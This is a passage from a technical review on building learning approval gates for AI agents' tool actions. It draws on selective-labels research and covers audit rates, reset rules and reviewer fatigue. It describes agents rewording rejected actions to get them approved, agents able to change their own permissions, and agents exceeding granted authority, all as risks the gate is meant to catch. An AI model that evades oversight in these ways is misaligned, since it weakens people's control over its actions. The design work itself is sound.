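Another experiment used records of criminal offenders in Florida, including whether police rearrested them within two years. The simulated decision was whether to release each person, and only a release produced a label. Rules with a fixed cutoff did slightly better at first, but rules that gave everyone some chance of release had earned more in total by about halfway through the 200 rounds of learning. Kilbertus and colleagues caution that the original records probably have selective labels themselves, so this test can't show how the rules would perform on the whole population.

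### The neural "bank loan problem"

*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studies the same loop with neural networks. A lender gains 1 from a repaid loan, loses 1 from a default and gets 0 from a refusal. If the network wrongly predicts default for some group, the lender refuses the whole group and never sees the repayments that would correct the network.

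Their method, PLOT, takes some of the applicants that the network would refuse and temporarily adds them to its training data, labeled as if they had repaid. It then retrains a copy of the network and grants each of them a loan if the copy predicts repayment. A few invented repayments can change the prediction when the network has seen few similar applicants, but not when it has seen many of them default.

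The tests turned three classification datasets into loan problems. The datasets covered people's incomes, responses to a bank's marketing, and handwritten digits. Each had five runs of 2,000 rounds, with 32 cases per round. PLOT had the lowest regret on the digits and was competitive on the other two. Its results also varied much less between runs than those of NeuralUCB or a greedy method that always followed its current prediction. Greedy learners getting stuck in some runs but not others could explain the greedy method's variation, although the published curves don't show whether that was the cause. Among cases that the network would have refused, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one.

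A gate doesn't always get stuck. Pacchiano and colleagues cite an earlier spam-filtering study in which a simple greedy strategy did better than the apple-tasting method of Helmbold and colleagues.

Correcting wrong acceptances is also easier for a lender than for a gate, because a bad loan eventually defaults and the lender can learn from it. A gate gets no such feedback when it wrongly allows an action, so PLOT's optimism would lead the gate to run doubtful actions without learning whether the reviewer would have approved them.

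### Customs inspection and the allowing loop

Customs offices have the opposite gap, because they don't learn whether the shipments they let through were fraudulent. Officers inspect a small share of imports, often 1% to 5%. Inspecting a shipment is like asking the reviewer, and letting it through is like allowing an action.

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, using records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all of their imports for four or five years. Almost every shipment therefore had a label, including those that a selective system would have let through. They replayed these records as if officers could inspect only 10% of shipments. Each week, a fraud-detection model called DATE chose which shipments to inspect and learned only from those. In a second version, DATE chose 90% of the shipments to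 inspect and the rest were chosen at random.

| Country | Imports | Share fraudulent | DATE alone | DATE with a tenth random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The last two columns give the extra duty collected as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections. In country T, DATE alone did little better than choosing every inspection at random, which collected 11.1%. Kim and colleagues estimate that the random inspections themselves accounted for only about 1% of revenue, so most of the improvement must have come from what the model learned from them.

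They attribute the failure in country T to drift. For one group of goods, two countries were the main suppliers in 2015, but a third took over from 2017. A model that inspected only what already looked suspicious kept adding data without learning the new patterns.

In the other two countries, the loop did little harm. The random inspections raised revenue by less than two percentage points, and in country N they lowered the share of inspections that found fraud from 88.2% to 87.9% of the maximum. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth country and likewise found that the amount of exploration needed differed between countries. A gate's designer therefore can't copy a suitable share of extra questions from another company, or know in advance whether the shop resembles country N or country T.

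### Can old approval logs train a gate?

A company that has used manual approval for months already has many labels, and starting a new gate without them would be wasteful. If the reviewer answered every request in that period, the log has a label for each one and avoids the selective labels problem. A designer can fit a model to part of the log and test it on the rest.

Many logs look complete but leave out the commands that users trust most. Once a user saves an allow rule, the commands it covers no longer receive labels.

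Missing labels harm training less than evaluation, provided that the old gate used only logged features to choose what to ask about. Suppose it asked about every production change and a tenth of test edits. The labels for each target are still representative of that target, so a model that includes the target as a feature can learn both approval rates. But the labels overrepresent production changes, so any overall figure calculated from that mixture will be wrong.

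Even a complete log can show only whether a new gate's individual decisions match the reviewer's, not how a whole session would have turned out. If the gate had blocked a migration that the reviewer approved, the rest of that session would have gone differently.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

A standard method corrects the mixture by giving more weight to labels that the old gate was unlikely to collect. The propensity, *q*, is the probability that the old gate would ask about an action. Each labeled action counts 1/q times:

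estimated total loss = Σ (loss on a labeled action)/q.

Suppose the old gate asked about test edits at random 10% of the time and always asked about production changes.

| | Test edits | Production changes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 900 | 100 |
| Probability of asking, q | 0.1 | 1 |
| Labels | 90 | 100 |
| Approvals | 89 | 40 |
| Weight of each label | 10 | 1 |

The log contains 129 approvals among 190 labels, or 68%. With the weights, the approvals add up to 890 + 40 = 930 out of 1,000, or 93%.

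The designer can use the same weights to evaluate a new gate that would allow all test edits and ask about all production changes. The one rejected test edit counts as ten, so the designer estimates ten false allows, with a loss of 100. The production reviews add 100, for a total loss of 200. Without the weights, the designer would count only one false allow and estimate a total loss of 110.

Kilbertus and colleagues use this correction to learn a new lending rule from loans made under an old one, dividing each loan's profit by the probability that the old rule would have granted it. Mai and colleagues use it to learn what share of inspections to make random. They try one share each week and observe only its result, so they divide the reward by the probability of having chosen that share.

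Small propensities make the estimate unreliable. If the old gate had asked about only 1% of test edits, the log would have nine labels for them, each with a weight of 100. About 90% of the time, none of the nine would be a rejection, and the estimate would be zero false allows, when the true number is about ten. Most of the rest of the time, one would be a rejection, and the estimate would be 100.

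The method fails completely when the propensity is zero. Suppose the old gate allowed all 900 test edits. None of them has a label to weight, so the formula leaves them out. Allowing them has a loss of 90 if the reviewer would have approved 99% of them, and 9,000 if the reviewer would have rejected them all. The log would be identical in both cases, so no statistical method could distinguish them without further assumptions.

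This affects the cautious rule from the earlier sections, which either always asks about an action or never does. Its log still supports some comparisons. Suppose a new gate would allow some of the actions that the old gate asked about and treat all others as before. The labels show how the change would affect the loss on the newly allowed actions, and the unknown loss on the others is the same for both gates. The designer can therefore tell which gate is better, but not how many false allows either one makes. If the new gate would instead ask about actions that the old one allowed, the log doesn't show whether the extra questions are worthwhile.

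### A claim that approved history needs no correction

Miroshnichenko (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, argues that human approval removes this problem. A bandit recommends a nightly price for a rental property, a manager accepts it or sets a different one, and the bandit learns from whether somebody books. According to the paper's main theorem, if the same manager also approved prices under an older pricing system, the prices actually charged follow the same distribution in both periods. The bandit could then use the old records without weighting them, and so shorten its slow initial learning period from about 150 episodes to about 30.

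A simple case contradicts the theorem. Suppose the manager accepts 90% of recommendations and otherwise charges the standard price. The old system always recommended the standard price, and the new one always recommends 20% more. Guests paid the standard price every night under the old system, but pay it on only 10% of nights under the new one. The manager follows the same rule in both periods, but the prices differ because the recommendations do.

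According to the paper's own appendix, the distributions match only if the manager overrides everything or the two systems make the same recommendations. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.000 from a test comparing the old and new prices. This is strong evidence that the two distributions differ, but the paper interprets it as a strong match.

The appendix then makes a weaker argument, that old records are good enough to set the bandit's starting estimates as long as both systems choose from the same list of prices. This is partly right, because if the records include everything that influenced both price and demand, a booking at a given price is equally informative whoever proposed that price. But this is true of any bandit and has nothing to do with human approval. The records also give no information about listed prices that nobody ever charged.

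Ignoring the circumstances of each night adds a bias to the starting estimates described in the appendix. Suppose the old system charged a high price on busy nights, when 80% of nights sold, and a low price on quiet nights, when 40% sold. The bandit would start with a higher estimated chance of a sale at the high price, even though that price might have sold only 10% of the time on quiet nights.

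### From 150 episodes to 30?

The paper's simulation doesn't support the fivefold reduction either. It compared a bandit that started from nothing with one that started from the old records, over 200 simulated nights and 15 runs. Dividing the published totals by the number of nights gives the average regret per night:

| Nights | Started from nothing | Started from old records |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0.0436 | 0.0385 |
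| 51–100 | 0.0422 | 0.0375 |
| 101–200 | 0.0365 | 0.0363 |

The bandit's regret fell by 3% after the first 50 nights, but it should have fallen sharply if the old records had let the bandit finish most of its learning by night 30. Over all 200 nights, the records lowered total regret by 6.4%, about as much as the other bandit accumulated in 14 nights at its final rate. That is a useful reduction, but far short of the 120 episodes the paper claims.

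Even this smaller benefit is uncertain. The records come from one property with 85 booked nights, and the simulated guests followed a demand model fitted to the same records that gave the bandit its head start. Miroshnichenko acknowledges that this may be circular. The number 30 also appears in the method, which ignores a property's own history until the property has at least 30 booked nights.

A third bandit in the simulation used the old records with inverse-propensity weights and had the highest total regret, at 9.6, compared with 7.9 for the bandit that started with no data. The weights had reduced about 1,100 records to the equivalent of 52. This shows how noisy the correction can be, but not that leaving it out is safe. The old pricing system was deterministic, so most prices had a propensity of zero on any given night, and the records couldn't show what guests would have done at those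 prices, with or without the weights.

Miroshnichenko expects the result to hold in other fields where people must approve decisions, including lending, and names tool use by language models as a future application. Kilbertus and colleagues found that a bank that learns from records made under a strict lending rule could end up with a useless rule. An approval gate has even less to learn from than a bank, because its log lacks labels for both the actions it allowed and those it blocked. The shop could reasonably start a new gate from a month of records in which the reviewer answered every request, but only for the kinds of action the agent proposed that month.

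## How can new and previously rejected actions stay under review?

Once a gate stops sending a kind of action to the reviewer, it gets no more feedback on that kind, so the designer has to decide in advance when the gate must send such actions for review again. This matters most for actions the reviewer has never seen or once rejected.

### New features and new combinations

The linear gate flags some new actions for review without any extra rule. After its 24 routine approvals, the width factor was 0.2 for a routine action and 1.02 for the first production migration. When an action has a yes-or-no feature that no answered action had, that feature adds exactly 1/λ under the square root. With λ = 1, the width factor for such an action stays at or above 1, however many routine approvals the gate has received.

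With an upper threshold of 0.9 and an estimate near 1, the gate sends an action with an unseen feature for review only if β/√λ is above 0.1. If β = 0.3, a λ above 9 is too large to trigger that review. With λ = 20 and 1,000 routine approvals, the lower bound for the first production migration is 0.91, so the gate runs it without review.

The gate should also create a separate feature whenever a new tool name appears. Without one for a new payment tool, the gate may treat a refund as a routine action. A shared "unknown tool" feature only delays the problem. After 24 routine approvals and one approval for each of nine unknown tools, the lower bound reaches 0.9, and the gate runs the tenth unknown tool without review.

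New combinations of familiar features are harder to catch. The production deletion in the earlier example had a width of only 0.05 because the reviewer had approved production actions and deletions separately. Such combinations can also form over several steps, as when an agent exports customer addresses for a report and later uploads a file to a partner's server. The reviewer normally approves both actions, but together they could leak the customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies such requests by comparing ordinary approval screens with one that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences. A gate needs similar information in its context, such as whether the session has already read customer data.

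### Starting estimates, distance tests and minimum counts

A new kind of action should start with an estimate that makes the gate ask for approval. The uniform prior in the earlier example does this, but the gate then stops asking after only nine approvals. A prior equivalent to five approvals and five rejections also gives a starting estimate of 0.5, but the gate then needs 41 approvals before it stops asking. The designer therefore chooses both the starting estimate and how quickly approvals can change it.

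Ou suggests setting the starting estimate from R-Judge, a public collection of agent records people have labeled safe or unsafe. This might improve the gate's first guess, but other people's labels don't give the shop's agent permission to act. Similarly, feedback in the *Proactive Service Agents* framework updates the system's beliefs but not its permissions. A fixed default is simpler. Drupal's *Per-tool approval mode*, a feature proposal for agents in the website software, requires approval for every call to a tool nobody has configured.

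An out-of-distribution test checks whether a new action is unlike those the reviewer has already reviewed. The simplest version finds the closest reviewed action and counts the features that differ. After the shop's 300 approvals, ordinary test actions, production reads and test deletions all have exact matches. A production deletion stands out because it differs from its closest match in one feature. But with 20 features, two routine edits might differ in three or four, so a difference of one would look normal.

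The designer also has to choose a cutoff. If it flags 1% of ordinary actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need ten extra reviews a day, even if none of its actions are new. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) uses such a test after an agent has gained autonomy. If the system's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs passes a limit, the agent automatically loses some autonomy for that skill. The paper doesn't give a formula for this uncertainty.

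The gate can ask for review until it has a minimum number of answers for each action type, such as each combination of tool, target and reversibility. This doesn't require a measure of distance. The count for production deletions starts at zero, so the gate asks about the first ones whatever the linear model predicts. With a minimum of ten, a type that the reviewer rejects 20% of the time still has an 11% chance of getting ten approvals in a row, so the gate should apply its usual thresholds as well.

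The number of reviews needed grows with the number of action types. With a minimum of ten reviews per type, 40 types need 400 reviews, or about two weeks at 30 a day. The 1,008 combinations in Ou's simulation would need 10,080, or about 11 months. Types should therefore be broad for harmless actions and narrow where a mistake could be serious.

### What should happen after a rejection?

A rejection can mean "never", "not now" or "not like this", and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't distinguish them. According to Wang and colleagues, some products let reviewers say more. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people edit an action before approving it, and the coding agent Devin lets them comment on a plan during review. An edit is especially useful for a learning gate because it provides both a rejected action and an approved alternative.

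In a variant of the earlier backup example, the reviewer would approve 5% of production migrations before the shop sets up backups and 90% afterward. The table compares four rules, using the usual losses of 1 for a review and 5 for a wrongful block.

| Rule after a rejection | Average loss over 100 proposals before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Block permanently | 25 | Loses 4.5 per proposal indefinitely |
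| Review every proposal | 100 | Loses 1 per proposal, with no delay |
| Block, but review every 20th proposal | 29 | Blocks nine or ten more on average before the next review |
| Block until the context changes | 25 | Asks at once if the context includes backups, otherwise never |

Combining the last two rules protects against changes the designer didn't foresee, with little extra effort. Requiring review of every proposal is better for actions whose approval probability is above the lower threshold of 0.2.

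After the gate blocks an action type, the first approval should send every later proposal of that type to review. If full review resumed only once the type's average recovered, a type with 20 rejections would need five approvals to get back above 0.2, which would take about 100 proposals at one review per 20. A single approval still isn't enough evidence to run the action without review.

The opposite question is how quickly to withdraw permission when a reviewer rejects an action that the gate usually allows. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes that one failed check should increase oversight immediately, while only a long run of good results should relax it. Suppose the shop requires 29 approvals in a row after any rejection. An action type that the reviewer approves 97% of the time would need about 47 reviews on average to regain permission,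 and one approved 90% of the time would need about 202.

This rule is slow to restore permission to bad types, but it also penalizes good ones for a single rejection. Zagarella acknowledges that a long waiting period makes recovery from a false alarm disproportionately slow. Weber and Taneja instead base changes on the rate of corrections, so that ordinary variation doesn't keep moving a skill between levels. The shop could use the stricter rule in production and the correction rate in the test workspace.

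### Reworded resubmissions

An agent may respond to a rejection by proposing the same action in different words. Suppose the reviewer rejects nine versions of a command that empties the orders table, then approves the tenth by mistake. If the gate keeps a separate record for each wording, the tenth has one approval and an estimate of 0.67. Grouping all ten versions gives one approval in ten and lowers the estimate to 0.17, which is low enough for the gate to block the command. A reviewer who makes this mistake only 5% of the time still has a 40% chance of approving at least one of ten independent attempts.

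The gate should group actions by their effect, including the target, the operation and whether anyone can undo it. After a rejection, if the gate can't work out the effect of a script, it can send the reviewer every later action in the same task that involves the same target, along with the earlier rejection. Approvals from other tasks shouldn't count toward approving these actions.

A rejected action should still go back to the reviewer if the circumstances have really changed, for example if the agent makes a backup and proposes the migration again. Adding a comment that the migration is safe doesn't count as a change. The gate should verify that the backup exists, without relying on the agent's description, before sending the migration back to the reviewer.

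*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a system that scores how agents react to refusals. When the system refuses an action, it explains which parts of the agent's reasoning would have to change to get a different result. A successful retry that acknowledges the refusal raises the agent's "adaptability" score, while a retry that doesn't acknowledge it lowers the score slightly. This discourages blind repetition, but an agent that wins approval by rewording its request gets the same credit as one that makes the action safer.

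### Actions that learning should never automate

Suppose a wrong deletion in production is as bad as 10,000 reviews. The gate should then allow a deletion without review only if the probability of approval is above 0.9999. It would take about 30,000 approvals without a rejection to establish this with 95% confidence, or 82 years at one deletion a day. Allowing deletions sooner would rely on their similarity to other actions, the assumption that failed in the earlier example. Irreversible actions with losses this large need a fixed rule that no learned estimate can override.

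Actions that could change the gate also need a fixed rule. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents that can edit files in a user's project folders without asking. They always need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because they could otherwise change their own permissions. A learning gate should protect its rules, stored answers and audit rate in the same way.

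Users can set some of these rules themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant in one group wrote four rules beforehand that determined whether the agent's actions ran, stopped or went to the participant. An "always ask" rule still relies on the person who answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study of 113 people by Yan in which a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The shop should therefore block any action it never wants to run.

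### How many allowed actions to audit

For everything else, audits show whether the gate's automatic decisions are still right. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends periodic spot checks even after an agent has gained more autonomy. The number of checks needed depends on how quickly the shop wants to find a problem.

Suppose the gate allows test edits but sends a random share ε of them to the reviewer before they run. The reviewer's standards then change, so that they would now reject a share q of all test edits. Each edit now has probability εq of being audited and rejected, so the first rejection takes an average of 1/(εq) edits. With ε = 0.05 and q = 0.5, that is 40 edits.

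| Share audited, ε | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Average false allows before the first rejected audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 5% | 40 | 200 | 2,000 | 19 |
| 20% | 10 | 50 | 500 | 4 |

The last column doesn't depend on q. When the reviewer would reject fewer edits, the first rejected audit comes later, but false allows also accumulate more slowly. The average number of false allows before that audit is 1/ε − 1, so at L = 10, auditing 5% of actions means an average loss of 190 before the first rejected audit. Some delays are much longer than average. With ε = 0.05 and q = 0.5, one in 20 lasts more than about 120 edits.

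A designer can use this to choose the audit rate. If standards change once every N actions and the gate reacts to the first rejected audit, the loss per change is roughly εN for audits plus L/ε for false allows. The total is lowest at

ε = √(L/N),

with L measured in reviews. For L = 10 and one change every 4,000 actions, this gives 5%. For production actions with L = 200, it gives 22%. The shop can only guess how often standards will change, but the formula shows that a twentyfold increase in L calls for auditing about 4.5 times as many actions.

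If the reviewer approves all 300 randomly audited actions, the shop can be 95% confident that the rejection rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no rejections in 300 audits only 4.9% of the time. At an audit rate of 5%, 300 audits take about 6,000 allowed actions. The calculation assumes that the reviewer answers correctly and that the rejection rate stays the same.

This limit applies to the overall rate, so a small group of very bad actions can go unnoticed. If 1% of allowed actions use a cleanup script that the reviewer would always reject, 300 random audits still have a 4.9% chance of missing it. If the audits include three uses of another rare script and the reviewer approves all three, the 95% upper limit on that script's rejection rate is 63%. The shop should therefore audit rare or dangerous types at higher rates and calculate their limits separately.

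The gate can also target some audits where there are signs of trouble. In *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (2026), a learner receives an easily obtained diagnostic after each choice, then decides whether to use one of a limited number of trusted assessments. The shop's gate could similarly audit a tool more often after website errors rise. These extra audits wouldn't count toward the 300, because the gate wouldn't choose them at random. The paper assumes a stationary setting, so its method isn't designed to detect changes in standards.

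Blocked actions also need audits. At a 5% audit rate, an acceptable action is wrongly blocked an average of 19 times before its first approval, with a loss of 5 each time.

### Forgetting and change detection

After an audit reveals a change, old answers can keep the estimate wrong. Discounting multiplies the weight of each old answer by a factor slightly below 1 whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.98, all the answers together never carry more weight than 50 new ones. A sliding window keeps only the latest answers, for example the last 50.

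Suppose the reviewer has approved 100 test edits and then starts rejecting half of them. The average of all the answers falls below 0.9 after 26 new ones. With discounting or a window of the last 50 answers, the average falls below 0.9 after ten or eleven. If answers come only from auditing 5% of edits, discounting or the window shortens the delay from about 520 edits to about 220.

If the gate forgets too quickly, it can't learn. The linear gate needed 24 approvals in a row before it allowed routine actions, so with a window of 20 it would always require approval for them.

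Forgetting old answers doesn't by itself collect new labels. If the gate allows all test edits and audits none, a window of the last 50 answers will hold the same 50 approvals a year later. Discounting answers by age does eventually make the gate ask again, provided that its starting estimate would make it ask. With a half-life of 30 days, 100 approvals count as fewer than 24 after about 62 days, and the linear gate starts asking again. At 100 edits a day, about 6,200 edits will have run without review by then. Ou suggests a query rule that considers how recent the evidence is, but leaves it for future work.

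Change detection looks for a sudden difference between new answers and old ones. Ou recommends it for abrupt changes, such as a move to a new codebase. One method, long used in factory quality control, keeps a running score that never falls below zero. Suppose the reviewer used to reject 1% of test edits, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 20%. Each rejection adds ln(0.20/0.01), or 3.0, and each approval subtracts 0.21. If the alarm goes off at 4, one rejection won't trigger it, but two will if there are no more than nine approvals between them.

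If the rejection rate rises to 50%, this alarm takes about four audits to go off, which is 80 edits if 5% are audited. A gate that reacts to the first rejection would take 40 edits, but it would give a false alarm about once per 100 audits, compared with about once per 1,000 for this alarm. After an alarm, the gate should discard the old answers about that type of action and ask about every new one until it has enough evidence again.

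### When the agent's model is replaced

Replacing the agent's model doesn't change the reviewer's standards, so an earlier objection to emptying the orders table still applies. But the new model may propose different actions. It may also write worse code within an action that the gate describes only as "edit a file", so approvals of the old model's edits are weaker evidence about the new model's edits.

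The shop should therefore keep its fixed rules and learned blocks, cancel approvals that apply to the current session, and restart its audit totals and change detector. It can keep the reviewer's answers but give them less weight, preferably by scaling each type's answers down so that they count as at most 15. A type with only approvals then needs nine new ones before the linear gate allows it again. Multiplying every count by 0.2 would treat types unequally, because a type with 100 approvals would drop to 20 and need four new ones, while a type with 1,000 would drop to 200 and need none.

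Other changes may also deserve a partial reset. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists changes to prompts, tools, settings, memory, learned skills and subagents, and describes systems in which agents revise some of these as they run. Restarting the gate after every small revision would send almost every action to a person for approval. The shop could instead raise its audit rate from 5% to 20% for the next 500 actions, which would add 75 reviews.

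### Earned and expiring autonomy

Permission can become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 44 incidents in which agents carried access or authority beyond what the user had granted, 28 of them involving agents with higher autonomy. The paper recommends checking both what the user first authorized and whether that permission expires or comes up for renewal when circumstances change.

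The simplest remedy is an expiry date, but it can create a lot of work for the reviewer. If the shop has 40 action types and each needs 24 new approvals every month, the reviewer gets 960 requests, or 32 a day. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses gradual decay for skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. By default, trust in a skill halves about every 69 days without an update, and an update triggers a new evaluation. The decay addresses neglected software, but an approval gate should also treat an update as a reason for another review.

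Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice and Sato's progressive trust both require a person to approve any increase in an agent's autonomy, but they differ in how an agent loses autonomy.

| | Digital Apprentice | Progressive trust |
|---|---|---|
| What earns autonomy | A low and falling correction rate for one skill, plus a quality check if available | Five scores above their thresholds, with at least 20 sessions behind each |
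| How the agent loses autonomy | Automatically, after too many corrections or unfamiliar inputs | By a recommendation, which a person usually has to approve |
| Effect of inactivity | No fixed expiry | Scores move back toward 0.5, with half-lives of 30 to 60 days |

The Digital Apprentice moves each skill from observation to reviewed drafts and finally to independent action. Its promotion rule requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a skill that never needed correction from advancing, because its rate can't fall below zero. The demotion rule also relies on the correction rate, but people intervene only in exceptional cases once a skill runs independently, so a low rate may just mean that few people are checking. Random audits would make the rate meaningful.

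In Sato's scheme, decay changes an agent's scores but doesn't automatically reduce its authority. In the draft's example, an agent returns after 45 idle days with its judgment score down from 0.88 to 0.69, but keeps the highest of three authority levels. The draft also contradicts itself. One rule forbids a score from rising without new evidence, while another lets a low score rise toward 0.5 during inactivity. The introduction allows automatic reductions in authority after strongly negative behavior, but the detailed rules permit them only at the lowest level of urgency, so the most serious cases have to wait for a person. This is the reverse of what a gate should do. The draft also has no rule for a replaced model, so a new model under the same agent identity would keep its predecessor's scores.

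Sato published the first version on May 24, 2026, and it was set to expire on November 24. A new version followed on September 5 and is valid until March 5, 2027. It is still an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed.

Neither proposal includes a test of whether earned autonomy is safer. The scores in Sato's example are illustrative. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, but they didn't promote or demote any skills in it. One language model wrote professional advice and another graded it, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. When the topics changed, the average grade fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and switching to a different way of generating answers restored it.

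## What if the reviewer is tired, inconsistent or poorly informed?

Audits, expiry dates and change detection all compare the gate's decisions with the reviewer's answers, so they can't detect when those answers are wrong. A careless approval does harm twice, because the action runs and the gate then counts the approval as evidence that similar actions are acceptable.

### How careless approvals change the estimates

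Suppose the shop's agent keeps proposing to copy the customer list to an outside server. The reviewer would reject every one of these exports after reading the request properly, but approves 30% of them out of habit. More answers only shrink the confidence width around that 30%. Because 0.3 is above the blocking threshold of 0.2, the gate keeps sending exports to the reviewer, unless a run of early rejections triggers a block. Over 100 reviewed proposals, 30 exports go ahead. If each review counts as a loss of 1 and each export as a loss of 10, the same as a false allow, the total loss is 400, compared with zero if the gate had blocked them all.

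More generally, if a share *p* of a type's actions deserve approval and the reviewer carelessly approves a share *r* of the rest, the approval rate in the data is

p + r(1 − p).

With r = 0.3, the reviewer approves 90% of the actions in a type where 86% deserve approval, so the gate starts allowing that type. This is the right decision with this reviewer. A review prevents harm only when the reviewer rejects the action, which happens 10% of the time, so it prevents an average loss of 1, equal to the loss from doing the review.

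With this reviewer, the blocking threshold is too low. Asking now loses 1 + 3(1 − *p*) on average, because some harmful actions get through, while blocking still loses 5*p*. Blocking is therefore better than asking when *p* is below 0.5, which corresponds to an approval rate of 65% in the data. The gate should raise its blocking threshold from 0.2 to 0.65 and keep its upper threshold at 0.9.

The designer can't do this without knowing *r*, and can't infer *r* from the labels. A careful reviewer with good reasons to approve 30% of exports would produce the same data as a careless one who approved 30% but should have approved none. The overall approval rate of more than 90% doesn't distinguish between the two reviewers either.

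Ji and colleagues propose a model in which a person's bias can stretch or compress the scale of their ratings but never changes the order, so a learner can still find the best choice. A constant rate of careless approval meets this condition, because the approval rate still rises with *p*. But the right order isn't enough for a gate, which compares each estimate with a fixed threshold. The order can also change if the reviewer is more careless about requests that look routine. For example, a type that deserves approval 40% of the time is approved 70% of the time if r = 0.5, while one that deserves it 60% of the time is approved only 64% of the time if r = 0.1.

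Careless approvals also tend to come in bursts. The linear gate began allowing routine actions after 24 approvals in a row. For a type that deserves approval half the time, a reviewer who makes independent mistakes at r = 0.3 would give 24 straight approvals about once in 31,000 tries, but one who clears a backlog by approving everything in it would do so every time. The confidence width shrinks equally fast in both cases because its formula treats each answer as independent evidence. A simple precaution is to limit how many approvals from one sitting can count toward automatic approval, for example to five.

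Mistaken rejections are less dangerous than mistaken approvals. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable actions, even a type of action that always deserves approval will have an approval rate of only 90%, and the gate may keep sending it for review indefinitely.

### When reviewers disagree

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labeled 42 as safe to run, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge, such as installing an unfamiliar package or running a disguised delete command. Three language-model personas, prompted to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer, then labeled the same actions.

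The personas' agreement was κ = 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious and strict personas agreed fairly well, at 0.71, but the pragmatic one agreed with them at only 0.42 and 0.47. It labeled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious persona. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time.

These figures don't estimate how much people disagree. Turan gave the personas different attitudes to risk, so they were bound to disagree somewhat, and the hard cases would have increased the disagreement. Also, the personas judged whether an action needed approval, not whether to approve it.

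Disagreement between real reviewers would still affect a gate. Suppose the shop hires a second reviewer, and the two share requests equally. One approves every production read and the other rejects them all. A gate that pools their answers estimates the approval probability at 0.5 and keeps sending these reads for review, although each reviewer is predictable. Adding the reviewer's identity as a feature gives estimates close to 1 and 0, but the gate would then allow or block the same read depending on who was on duty. The shop has to choose one standard, because the labels can't show which reviewer is right.

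### Can more reviews make the result worse?

Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. A language model scored each of the 125 actions for risk, and Turan varied the score above which an action went to the reviewer.

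| Reviews before fatigue, C | Share sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that pass at that setting | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, the simulated system was safest when it asked the reviewer about only some of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue formula without studying any people, and says the result follows from that assumption. The high failure rates also reflect a poor risk score, which could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too. "Dangerous" includes the 52 actions that only needed approval, and a careful reviewer might well have approved some of them.

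The formula shows how fatigue increases the loss from a needless question. An extra review at the start of a long session moves every later review one place along the fatigue curve. This lowers the expected number of dangerous actions caught by 0.8 if every later request is dangerous, or by 0.08 if a tenth are. If each missed action counts as a loss of 10, the 0.08 drop adds 0.8 to the loss from the extra review, raising it from 1 to 1.8.

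Real fatigue may be much milder. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a published curve in which radiologists' recall (the share of true cases they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. On that curve, the same extra review would add only 0.12 to its cost.

The radiologists' initial detection rate matters more than its decline. A reviewer who catches 78% of bad actions when fresh would approve 22% of exports that should never run, which is already enough to keep those exports from meeting the threshold for blocking. Approving commands is very different from reading mammograms, so the shop would have to measure how often its own reviewer catches bad actions.

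### Spending a limited number of reviews

If the reviewer can answer only 30 requests a day, the gate has to choose the 30 where an answer would help most. Theorists study such problems as bandits with knapsacks, in which each choice uses up part of a fixed budget. Lykouris and Weng (2024) explain in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that a typical method learns a threshold for using the limited resource and uses it only where the expected benefit is higher than that threshold.

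With the usual losses, reviewing an action with an approval probability of 0.6 saves 2 on average, because the best alternative, blocking it, has an expected loss of 3. At 0.85, a review saves only 0.5. If a day brings 20 actions at 0.6 and 40 at 0.85, the gate should ask about all of the actions at 0.6 and ten of those at 0.85. Each review then takes the place of one that would have saved 0.5, which has the same effect as raising *c* from 1 to 1.5. On a day with 40 actions at 0.6, each review takes the place of one that would have saved 2, so the gate should ask about none of the actions at 0.85.

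A daily budget ignores waiting. Requests may arrive faster than the reviewer can answer them, and each new one delays those behind it. Lykouris and Weng model this for a social media platform. Each post has a type that the algorithm can see and a true harmfulness that only a human reviewer can see. Their algorithm, BACID, first assumes that the average harm of each type is known:

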